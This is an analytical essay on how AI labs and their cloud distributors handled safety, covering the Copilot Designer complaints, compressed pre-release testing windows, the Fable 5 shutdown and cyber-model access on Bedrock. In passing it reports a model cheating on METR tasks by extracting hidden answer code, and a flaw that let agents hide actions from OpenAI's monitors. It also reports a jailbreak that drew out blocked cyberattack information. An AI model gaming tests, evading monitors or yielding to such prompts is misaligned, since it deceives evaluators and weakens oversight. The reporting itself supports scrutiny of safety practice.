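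Microsoft could change its own filters without waiting for OpenAI. In November 2023 it blocked certain terms after people used its image generator to copy Disney's branding, according to the OECD's *Microsoft Restricts Bing AI After Disney-Inspired Copyright Violations* (2023). In March 2024 it blocked some of the prompts about abortion and drugs that had produced disturbing pictures, along with requests for images of children playing with assault rifles. Blocking words is a narrow remedy, and The Decoder reported that the generator still produced images of violent car crashes and Disney characters.

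Changing the app's age rating required no technical work. After Microsoft refused to withdraw the product, Jones asked it at least to add warnings and to rate the app for users aged 17 and over. Microsoft was instead advertising its Copilot brand during the Super Bowl with the words "Anyone. Anywhere. Any device." Designer was free and still carried a "preview" label, as Thurrott's *Microsoft Designer Adds New Safeguards to Block AI-Generated Porn Deepfakes* noted. Excusing the app's faults because it was unfinished is hard to reconcile with treating it as suitable for children.

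The Office of Responsible AI, which examined sensitive cases before release, took reports through an email address that reached five employees. Jones got no tracking number and knew of no deadline for a reply. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told him that the Office did not forward reports about the product to its team. Jones contrasted this with Microsoft's well-developed system for handling cyberattacks. According to the whistleblower organisation AIWI, Microsoft later said it had arranged meetings between him and its responsible AI staff. He eventually met Designer's managers.

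Microsoft did eventually accept outside scrutiny of Designer. Its later transparency report included an external assessment of the product, which the shareholder group Open MIC praised as a particularly effective case study.

### Whether the split between companies delayed the repair

Having two companies involved probably slowed the first report. Because OpenAI had built the model, Microsoft's security desk could close the case the day it arrived and give Jones OpenAI's web address. He then had to start again with OpenAI, and both companies could later say they had investigated, though neither had kept him informed. If one company had built the model and run the product, its security desk might still have misread the report, but it could not have sent him to another company.

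Microsoft was mostly responsible for the delay in fixing the pictures themselves. In his February 14 post, Jones complained about the pictures of abortion and of teenagers with rifles, and wrote that he had reported the rifles before. Microsoft blocked the prompts by March 8 by changing its own filters. This was at least 23 days after it had the complaint but only two days after his letters became public. If Microsoft needed OpenAI's help at all, it got it very quickly after the letters were published.

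Another case from late 2023 suggests that Microsoft was slow even when it didn't send the complaint elsewhere. Josh McDuffie, an artist, found that Microsoft's image generator would produce gory pictures of politicians and members of ethnic minorities, and reported it to Microsoft's bug bounty programme, which pays people who find flaws. According to The Decoder, Microsoft rejected the report because it did not count the problem as a security vulnerability, and blamed people for using the system in unintended ways. Microsoft responded only after a columnist, Geoffrey Fowler, asked about the pictures for The Washington Post's *Microsoft says its AI is safe* (2023). Both McDuffie and Jones found that Microsoft treated security flaws as urgent but had no good way to handle a product that made vile pictures.

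Companies that controlled every layer behaved quite differently from one another. When Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures, including people of colour in Nazi-era uniforms, Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people. Microsoft could presumably have done the same with Copilot Designer, but Google was responding to a public outcry, and Jones's complaints had drawn much less attention.

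xAI had the model, the product and the social network where people shared the results. In August 2025 its image tool, Grok Imagine, made sexual images of Swift from an otherwise innocuous prompt, according to Wikipedia's *Taylor Swift deepfake pornography controversy*. The following January, a coalition of 35 attorneys general was still demanding that xAI stop Grok from generating nonconsensual sexual images and remove those that remained, as the North Carolina Department of Justice (2026) announced. Owning every layer gave xAI the power to fix the problem but evidently did not make it do so quickly.

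I think a single company would have been almost as slow to act on Jones's complaints, unless they had drawn as much publicity as the Swift images. The split between OpenAI and Microsoft weakened the safeguards more than it slowed the repair. OpenAI had built some of its best protection into ChatGPT, and Microsoft released the same model in a product that, according to Jones, had weaker safeguards.

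## GPT-4o and later launches: whether distributors' deadlines shortened safety testing

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech, on May 13, 2024, after testing it for catastrophic risks in one week. The people who complained about the testing blamed OpenAI's own leaders. A distributor's deadline could in principle cause similar haste. If Microsoft has scheduled an event to show a new Copilot, or Amazon has promised a new version of its Alexa assistant, the lab supplying the model has a reason to finish testing in time.

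### GPT-4o's single week

The Washington Post reported on GPT-4o's safety testing that summer in an article that the Sun Journal republished. The model was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, then about five months old. Three people familiar with the matter said members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began, and the testers had to finish in one week despite employees' complaints.

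A representative of the testing team gave a more favourable account. He said he had realised in April that time would be short, and had agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team held rehearsals and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to start as soon as the model was ready. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results.

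The representative said a week was enough to complete the tests but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed". OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work. She said the company would allow more time in future.

In both accounts, OpenAI set the launch date before it tested the model. The fallback plan was sensible because it let OpenAI keep that date without releasing a model that had failed. But it could work only if testers found the problem within the week and OpenAI's leaders then agreed, days before a launch, that it was serious. Employees expected GPT-4o to pass, and nobody has shown that it had the catastrophic capabilities it was tested for. The employees complained that OpenAI had treated its new procedure as an afterthought the first time it mattered.

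GPT-4o's testing began before that week. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, reports that outside red-teamers had worked on early versions since March, about two and a half months before the launch. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), which reported the model's risk ratings, is dated August 8, almost three months after the launch. OpenAI's rule at the time allowed it to deploy only models that it rated "medium" or lower after adding safeguards, but outsiders could not check its reasons for GPT-4o's rating until the system card came out.

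### Testing times since 2024

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to evaluate o3, its next model, compared with six months for GPT-4 (summarised in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that some testers had less than a week. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said it had automated many of its tests, which would let it do the same work in less time.

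The contrast between six months and a few days probably overstates the change. METR, which tests how well models can work on their own, had about three weeks with o3, and GPT-4's testers may not have had the model for the whole six months. Later figures also vary too much to show a simple decline. Most of the later figures below come from miclchen, who compiled them with Claude's help and checked only some against the original documents.

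| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier version |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | About three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | About a week or less |
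| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations. Among the models with disclosed testing times, only GPT-5 came close. METR received access to it four weeks before release, although it is unclear whether that access lasted until launch day. Labs gave outside testers of the other models a fraction of the recommended time.

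Anthropic, which has the stronger reputation for caution, allowed some of the shortest testing periods. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, twelve days before the launch. It declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a commentary on the release, criticised even Anthropic for now leaving only a month or two between models and giving outsiders days to test them. Anthropic evidently recognised the problem, since its *System Card* (2026) for the model has a section headed "On evaluation integrity under time pressure".

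### What a fixed date does to testing

Testing makes a model safer only if someone can fix the faults it finds. Suppose a round of tests takes a week and fixing the faults takes another. In 20 working days, the lab can test the model, fix it and test it again, and its leaders still have a week to decide whether to release it. In five, testers can complete only one round, and any fixes have to wait until after the launch.

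When time is short, evaluators also tend to rely on tests they have already built. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, explain that with more time evaluators can design tests for a particular model, fix faulty ones and run them again. This reduces false alarms as well as missed dangers. But longer testing occupies the lab's staff and can disrupt its release schedule, so a lab with a fixed release date will be reluctant to allow it.

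GPT-4's testers did not find some dangerous capabilities until two months into their work, according to a person quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. Testers who know what to look for and have automated tools might find the same capabilities much faster today. They would have less of an advantage in finding a danger that no earlier model had posed.

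OpenAI had also committed to testing customised versions of its models, to learn what someone could do by training one further for a purpose such as making a biological weapon. These tests are slow and require special datasets and outside experts. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models. Outsource Accelerator quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that "the public deserves to know" if the company was not keeping its commitment. OpenAI replied that no agreed standard required such tests and that it disclosed what it did.

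Testers can start earlier if they use a checkpoint, a version of the model saved before training ends, but the lab may then release a model that behaves differently. A former OpenAI employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said its checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models. Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4.6, including some without safety training, and combined the highest scores that any of them achieved. This cautious approach reduces the risk of underestimating what the final model can do, but it doesn't show whether safeguards the lab adds later will work.

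Outside testers can lose the chance to influence a release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without first giving the UK AI Security Institute access. The institute's earlier findings had led Anthropic to change its defences. The institute could still test the new model later, but some customers would already be using it by then.

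Another approach is to separate outside testing from launches. In November 2026, Apollo agreed to place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. That summer, METR and Redwood Research had each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring for three weeks. They found a flaw that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had since fixed the flaws affecting its working safeguards, though the researchers had not verified this. Such reviews can continue regardless of launch dates, but they do not replace tests of the specific model customers will use.

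### Four possible sources of the deadline

A lab can set a launch date because of a distributor's product schedule, a contract term, a rival's announcement, or its own need for revenue or investment. The accounts of these launches support some of those explanations much better than others.

| Launch | Distributor's date | Contract term | Rival's announcement | Lab's revenue or fundraising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
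| GPT-4o | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Possible, from the timing | Possible, since OpenAI's leaders set the date |
| o3 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Reported | Reported, as customer demand |
| GPT-5.6 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Reported in general terms | Possible, since OpenAI had filed to go public |
| Other models listed earlier | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not established | Not established |

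OpenAI presented GPT-4o one day before Google opened its annual developer conference. The people who spoke to the *Post* did not say OpenAI chose the date to get its news out first, though that is plausible. The evidence about competitors is more direct for o3, because the *Financial Times*' sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

One person who had worked on testing o3 explained the hurry by saying, "Because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster." Some of that demand reaches OpenAI through Microsoft, whose customers pay to use OpenAI's models. A distributor whose customers want the next model could therefore add to the pressure without setting a deadline. This would be hard to distinguish from OpenAI's own wish for revenue, because both companies benefit from the same sale.

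Contract terms are the hardest to assess because the full agreements are confidential. The terms Microsoft and OpenAI have announced cover matters such as which cloud gets OpenAI's products first, which doesn't commit OpenAI to delivering a particular model by a particular day. Altman's testimony that Microsoft could not commercialise research that OpenAI held back also suggests that OpenAI controlled the timing, at least formally. An unpublished part of the agreement could still set a delivery date.

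Former employees describe haste at OpenAI as habitual rather than limited to one launch. William Saunders, a research engineer who resigned before GPT-4o came out, said he had seen a pattern of safety work being rushed to meet shipping dates. David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches, wrote in October 2026 that the company "sprints from one launch to the next", according to Reuters' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. If Robinson is right, removing one distributor's deadline would have changed little, because OpenAI would still have been rushing towards its next release.

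### Microsoft's events, Alexa+ and Siri

The *Post* did not mention Microsoft's or Apple's schedule in its account of the rushed tests. Microsoft held its developer conference eight days after the GPT-4o launch, and Apple announced that Siri would use ChatGPT four weeks after the launch. Either company might have wanted the model out by then, but the dates alone do not show that it did.

Apple's plans are an especially weak explanation for how quickly OpenAI tested GPT-4o, because ChatGPT did not reach Siri until December 2024. GPT-4o had been public for seven months by then, so OpenAI could have tested it for several more weeks without delaying Apple. Apple's schedule could matter more for the models it is building on Google's Gemini, because it needs them for its own assistant.

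Nothing in the published testing times connects Amazon's Alexa+ event to METR's short testing of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the timing is suggestive. METR did most of its work on the model in a single week. Anthropic released the model in February 2025, and two days later Amazon presented Alexa+, a new version of Alexa built partly on Claude. But Amazon designed Alexa+ to use several models, including its own, so it did not have to wait for one particular version of Claude.

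The accounts of shortened testing contain no direct evidence of pressure from Microsoft, Amazon or Apple. Such pressure is still possible, because the reporters mostly asked what had happened inside OpenAI, and its safety testers may not have known what the sales staff had promised to other companies.

GPT-5 provides some evidence that a distributor's launch does not always shorten testing. Microsoft put GPT-5 into its Copilot products on the day OpenAI released it, so the two companies must have coordinated. Yet METR had more time with GPT-5 than outside testers had with most other recent models. Microsoft's AI Red Team, with more than 70 experts, added several weeks of testing on successive versions, though the team was not independent of OpenAI.

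Distributors can also rush without shortening the lab's tests, as Microsoft did when it tried GPT-4 on Bing users in India. The length of a lab's tests is therefore an incomplete measure of how much a distributor's rush affects safety.

### The US government's request to delay GPT-5.6

In June 2026, the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to slow the release of GPT-5.6 by limiting it at first to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

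Officials worried that hackers could use GPT-5.6 to attack computer systems. A source told Gold (2026), in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, that both OpenAI and the government considered it "on par" with Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability had already alarmed officials. Earlier in June, Anthropic had taken two models offline to comply with a government order blocking foreign nationals from using them, so OpenAI would have known that the government could issue orders as well as requests. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos*, a source also said Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval.

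Trump had signed an executive order that month allowing the government up to 30 days to vet the most advanced models before release, but participation was voluntary and officials had not finished the rules. Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI accepted this arrangement but objected to it as a long-term default, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI limits its newest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

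OpenAI had already concluded that GPT-5.6 did not cross the company's risk threshold, so the government was asking for more caution than OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI had used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time (computing time on AI chips) to test the model, according to The Tech Portal's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout delayed amid US national security review* (2026). That figure doesn't measure how long people had to study the results, since 10,000 chips could do that much computing in 70 hours.

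METR (2026) tested the finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in the family, but could not measure its abilities reliably. METR measures a task's length by how long a person needs to complete it, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting the hidden code that contained a task's answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. A later release date would have solved this problem only if METR had used the extra time to build tests that were harder to cheat on.

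OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6's public release by only about two weeks, opening the model to a small group of customers on June 26 and to the public on July 9. In between, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the model, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reports that Altman said the company had made "many changes" during those talks. He had reason to present the delay as productive, but if he was right, two weeks was long enough to act on the reviewers' findings.

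OpenAI accepted the delay even though a successful launch would have helped it attract investors. It had filed confidentially on June 8 to sell shares to the public, according to the Miami Herald. The accounts describe negotiations between OpenAI and federal officials, and mention no role for Microsoft or Amazon in deciding when the model was ready.

Later that year OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra on its own initiative, shelving the planned release. In November it acknowledged that its new safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases". These requirements were a stronger commitment than its staff's promise after GPT-4o to allow more time for testing, because OpenAI had given up a planned launch date to meet them.

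## Claude, GPT, Grok and DeepSeek on the large clouds: what distributors check and what labs adopted from them

Once a lab has finished testing a model, each cloud company that wants to sell it has to add it to a catalogue. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells models through Bedrock. Microsoft sells them through Foundry, which offers OpenAI's models, Claude, xAI's Grok and R1, from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. A distributor that runs a second safety check should do it at this point, before its customers can use the model.

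Cloud sales could also have changed the labs. Banks, hospitals and government agencies ask suppliers for audits and guarantees about data, and a lab that wants their business must provide these or sell through a company that already does. These demands might have made the labs more careful about dangerous models, or only about customers' data.

### What a cloud company checks

Neither Amazon nor Microsoft appears to publish a safety standard that a lab's model must meet before the company will sell it. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard does cover services like Foundry, and Microsoft reports that its AI Red Team has worked on detecting backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) in models whose weights anyone can download. Microsoft has few other ways to find out what the developer of a model like R1 put into it.

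Once a model is on sale, the cloud companies rely heavily on automated filters. Microsoft's default filters cover hateful, sexual and violent content and self-harm. AWS uses classifiers, programs that label prompts and answers by type of harm. In early June 2026, according to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS checked for violations of the lab's usage policy as well as its own rules. If it found signs of a violation, it could email the customer to ask for an explanation and suspend customers who didn't reply or comply.

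No one at AWS read the prompts, and AWS did not store them. The labs knew even less, because AWS ran their models in accounts the labs could not enter, as AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains. AWS could send a lab statistics from its classifiers, but not the text they were based on. As with OpenAI's cyber models, this protected customers' secrets but meant that no one could investigate a suspicious series of requests.

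### DeepSeek R1 and Grok on Microsoft's cloud

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, and Microsoft added it to Foundry nine days later. Microsoft said it had red-teamed the model and evaluated its safety, but it did not publish the results. Days afterwards, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported that R1 had failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts from a standard test. Microsoft may still have run its tests and decided that filters around the model were enough. Either way, R1's weakness at refusing harmful requests evidently did not keep it out of the catalogue.

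In May 2025 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a Senate hearing that the company did not let its employees use DeepSeek's own app, because of where the data went and the risk of propaganda. He said Microsoft had changed the model itself to remove harmful side effects, but he gave no details, so the claim is difficult to check. He may have meant MAI-DS-R1, a version of R1 that Microsoft had retrained and released in April. That was a separate model, so a customer who chose the original R1 would not have received its changes.

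Microsoft could retrain R1 because DeepSeek had published the weights, but it could retrain Grok 4 only if its contract with xAI allowed it.

Microsoft began offering Grok 3 in May 2025, days after the chatbot had raised a racist conspiracy theory in unrelated conversations on X. In July xAI released Grok 4, just after its chatbot had praised Hitler on X. That summer The Verge reported that Microsoft had become cautious about the new model and was limiting it to a private preview. Microsoft made Grok 4 generally available at the end of September, almost three months after its release.

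Microsoft did not publicly give safety as the reason for the wait, so the evidence that it was comes mostly from unnamed sources. If those sources were right, Microsoft was slower with Grok 4 than with R1 because xAI's failures were so public. Cisco's result was arguably as worrying, but it drew far less attention and R1 stayed on sale. This fits the pattern at Google, where fear of embarrassment prompted more caution than the harm did.

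Microsoft did not require Foundry's suppliers to be open with the public either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on how much they disclosed about their models and practices. xAI received 14 points out of 100, the joint lowest score, months after Microsoft began selling Grok.

### Who can read the prompts sent to Claude

In June 2026 Anthropic changed the rules for its most capable models. It released Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted customers and Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with more safeguards, to everyone else. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required prompts and answers to be kept for 30 days wherever customers used these models, including on other companies' clouds.

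Anthropic's reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. A filter that checks one message at a time can miss an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question, hoping one will work, or who divides a spying campaign into steps that each look innocent.

To use Fable 5 on Bedrock, customers had to let AWS share their data with Anthropic, whose staff might review it. AWS warned in its launch post that the data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary". Many customers had chosen Bedrock because their data stayed inside that boundary. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), a German user called the change a "deal breaker", and another user had health data covered by a legal agreement with AWS but not with Anthropic. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued that without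 its neutrality, Bedrock was just Anthropic's own service "with fewer features".

Farris also criticised how AWS introduced the setting. AWS released it at the same minute as the model, without notifying customers' security teams in advance, and put the instructions for blocking it across a company deep in the documentation. Anthropic had designed the rule to catch attackers, but AWS's launch made it easy for customers to share data before their own reviewers knew this was possible.

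In September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and a plan called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that keeps data in cloud storage the customer controls and still checks it for misuse. Anthropic developed it with more than 100 customers and Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The controls are meant to be equivalent whether a customer buys from Anthropic or from a cloud company, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

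AWS also took over reading suspicious prompts. A later version of its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, from November 2026, assigns this to AWS staff and rules out sharing the stored text with the labs.

| | Claude on Bedrock before June 2026 | Fable 5 at its launch | Fable 5 and 5.1 in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers kept | None | All, for 30 days | All, for up to 30 days, except for exempt customers |
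| People who may read them | None | Anthropic's reviewers | AWS's reviewers, if a classifier flags them |
| Shared with Anthropic | No | Yes | No |

Customers had made Anthropic compromise on data retention, Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models come with a new enterprise data*. The final design may well be better than the original, since AWS can detect patterns across requests without sending a hospital's records to another company.

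But the new system was not ready in September. When AWS launched Fable 5.1, it explained that until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 for internal purposes with no data kept, through the end of 2026. If Anthropic's argument in June was right, no one could detect an attack spread over many of those customers' requests during that time. Large, identifiable companies are unlikely to be spies or extortionists, though an intruder could use a stolen account. Anthropic accepted this gap because business customers valued their privacy, so in this case enterprise sales made a lab less cautious about catastrophic misuse.

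### Amazon's warning about Fable 5

No large cloud appears to have publicly refused a frontier lab's model on safety grounds. Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims* mentions that Microsoft restricted access to Fable 5, but because of Anthropic's data retention policy. It is unclear whether this affected Microsoft's customers or only its own staff.

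Amazon came closer to a refusal. Its researchers used a series of prompts to get Fable 5 to provide cyberattack information that the model's safeguards were supposed to block. On June 11, two days after the model's release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to senior US officials, according to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

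The next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, and Anthropic did not comply. Fortune (2026) reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, then ordered the company to get approval before giving any foreign national access, with criminal and civil penalties for disobeying. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for everyone, and it asked AWS to revoke access on Bedrock.

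People who knew of Amazon's findings disagreed about how serious they were. Anthropic argued that the method was narrow and relatively simple, and that it worked on other companies' models too. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had found security flaws by asking questions any defender would ask, and that the model was meant to answer such questions. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

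It is also unclear why Amazon ran the tests. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, while Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security. Amazon's warning is more credible because the company had money to lose, as a major investor in Anthropic and a seller of Fable 5. But it also builds competing models, so its interests were mixed.

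Amazon was already selling Fable 5 on Bedrock when it warned the government, so it had either missed the problem in its pre-launch checks or found it and sold the model anyway. Amazon also does not appear to have suspended sales when it gave the warning, because AWS told customers that it was withdrawing the model at Anthropic's request.

Amazon had a reasonable case for going to the government. If it had removed Fable 5 from Bedrock alone, customers could have bought the model from Anthropic, Google or Microsoft the same day, while a warning to officials could affect every seller at once. But going to the government also gave the decision to people who, by Anthropic's account, explained almost nothing about the threat, and it cut off hospitals and businesses that were using the model safely. Amazon could have asked Anthropic for a fix first, and it is not clear whether it did.

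The government had lifted the controls by July 1. Amy Herzog, AWS's chief information security officer, wrote in the company's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that Amazon's AI Red Team had worked with Anthropic to improve Fable's protections. She said she believed the new version gave attackers no significant new capabilities. When Fable's guardrails detect a dangerous request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

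Amazon found a weakness and then helped fix it, which is the best evidence that a distributor's expertise can make a lab's model safer. The same cooperation before June 9 might have spared both companies the shutdown. AWS had already been working with Anthropic on guardrails for models of this kind through Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected companies early access to Mythos.

### OpenAI's cyber models on Bedrock

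AWS and OpenAI share control of the cyber models that OpenAI sells through Bedrock. OpenAI offers two levels of access, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue provides general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive security work, while Red provides specialised models that can find flaws and reproduce attacks. Red included GPT-5.6 Cyber from August 2026 and GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI rates Critical, from December 1.

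A customer first enrols with OpenAI and then asks AWS for access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to AWS's *Daybreak Red*. OpenAI checks applicants' eligibility and requires a workshop with both companies, as Hardwareluxx's *OpenAI und AWS* reported in December. The terms in AWS's online marketplace allow customers to use the model only on systems they own or have permission to test.

| Task | OpenAI | AWS |
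|---|---|---|
| Vetting customers | Decides who can enrol | Helps customers apply, then arranges access on Bedrock |
| Monitoring use | Does not require customers to share data with it | Runs classifiers and keeps flagged traffic for up to 30 days |
| Cutting customers off | Could presumably end a customer's enrolment (inference) | Can suspend access to a model or to Bedrock |

OpenAI therefore decides which customers to trust, but AWS has the evidence of how they behave. If a customer used GPT-6 Cyber to attack someone else's network, AWS's classifiers would be the most likely to detect it, and OpenAI might learn of it only if AWS chose to warn it. The published terms do not make clear how quickly AWS would warn OpenAI, or whether AWS must act if OpenAI wants to remove a customer. AWS acted in June when Anthropic asked it to revoke Fable 5, but that request covered all users.

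Some customers can also avoid later review of their traffic. AWS (2026) allowed customers of the August models to request that it keep no data, even when a classifier had flagged their traffic. A security team may have good reason to ask for this, because a record of its unrepaired flaws would be valuable to a thief. But if AWS agrees, investigators would have no prompts to examine after an attack.

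To encourage companies to sign up, OpenAI has offered eligible customers in essential services $50,000 each in AWS credits, up to a total of $25 million, which would be enough for 500 customers. The subsidy may help water companies and hospitals that badly need better defences, but it also gives OpenAI a reason to approve applicants quickly, because the credits expire in March 2027. OpenAI says JPMorgan Chase already uses its cyber models on Bedrock to attack the bank's own systems and find weaknesses.

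Altman promised that OpenAI and AWS would release models simultaneously, and ITWeb's *AWS, OpenAI team up on cyber security* reports that this includes the forthcoming GPT-6.2 Cyber. Simultaneous releases leave AWS little chance to add its own check between the two companies' launches. AWS would have to test each model before OpenAI released it and, if it found a problem, delay its own sales or persuade OpenAI to wait.

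### What the labs' certificates cover

Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted credentials that large customers expect. Both have SOC 2 reports, in which an outside auditor examines a company's controls over security and related matters, and both offer hospitals business associate agreements, which cover the handling of patients' data under American law. An auditor also certified Anthropic against ISO 42001, the standard for managing AI, in January 2025.

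| Credential | What it examines or requires | Bearing on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | Whether security controls exist and, in the fuller version, whether they worked over several months | Can make it harder to steal a model's weights, if the audit covers the systems that store them |
| ISO 27001 | Whether the company manages information security systematically | Similar to SOC 2 |
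| ISO 42001 | Whether the company assigns responsibility for AI, assesses its risks and keeps improving its process | Requires a process, but sets no limit on dangerous capabilities |
| FedRAMP, for US government cloud services | Whether a cloud service has the security controls that federal agencies require | Protects the service and its data, but does not test what the model can do |
| Health-data agreement | How a supplier must protect patients' records | None |

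Stolen weights would let someone run a dangerous model without the lab's safeguards, so the security audits offer some protection against catastrophe. But a lab could hold every credential in the table without testing whether its model helps people make a pathogen. An ISO 42001 auditor would check that the lab has a process for assessing risks, but the lab would still choose which risks to accept.

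The timing doesn't show that the labs copied these credentials from their distributors. AWS announced ISO 42001 certification for Bedrock in November 2024, two months before Anthropic had its own. Preparing for such an audit usually takes longer than that, so Anthropic had probably started before AWS finished. Both companies sold to the same cautious customers, who could have prompted each to seek certification.

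Selling through a cloud can reduce a lab's need for credentials, because customers rely on the distributor's. The health-data customer who complained about Fable 5 had used Claude under an agreement with AWS. Government agencies can similarly use Fable 5.1 on AWS's separate cloud for the US government (AWS, 2026), so Anthropic gets customers who need high security without having to build that cloud itself. When Fable 5 began sending data to Anthropic, customers could no longer rely on the distributor's credentials alone and had to assess Anthropic as a supplier too.

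### Who wrote safety policy first

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023, six days before Amazon announced its investment. The policy was therefore not a response to having Amazon as an owner.

Six days is a short gap, though, and the two companies were presumably negotiating while Anthropic wrote the policy. Amazon had named Claude among Bedrock's first models that April, so Anthropic had a distributor months before it had the policy. Both companies had also made voluntary commitments at the White House in July, including testing models before release.

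The content of Anthropic's policy is better evidence than its date. Anthropic wrote about catastrophic misuse and models that act on their own, and it thanked the evaluation group now called METR for its help. In 2023, Amazon had no comparable published policy for Anthropic to borrow from. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, more than four years after Microsoft first invested in the company. Microsoft did not publish its own Frontier Governance Framework until February 2025, about 17 months after Anthropic's policy.

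Large technology companies addressed everyday harms before the labs did. Microsoft had its Responsible AI Standard before Anthropic existed. If the labs learned from these companies, it was more likely about fairness, privacy and security than about catastrophic risk, which the labs addressed first.

Sales to businesses did not reliably make labs more open. Wan and colleagues found that companies focused on business customers disclosed considerably more than others, and three of them, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, averaged 78 points. But Amazon, which also sells mainly to businesses, was in a middle group with Anthropic and OpenAI that averaged 36. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's score fell by 14 points and Anthropic's by five, while both were selling more to companies. The researchers had changed many of the questions, so a harder test may explain part of the fall.

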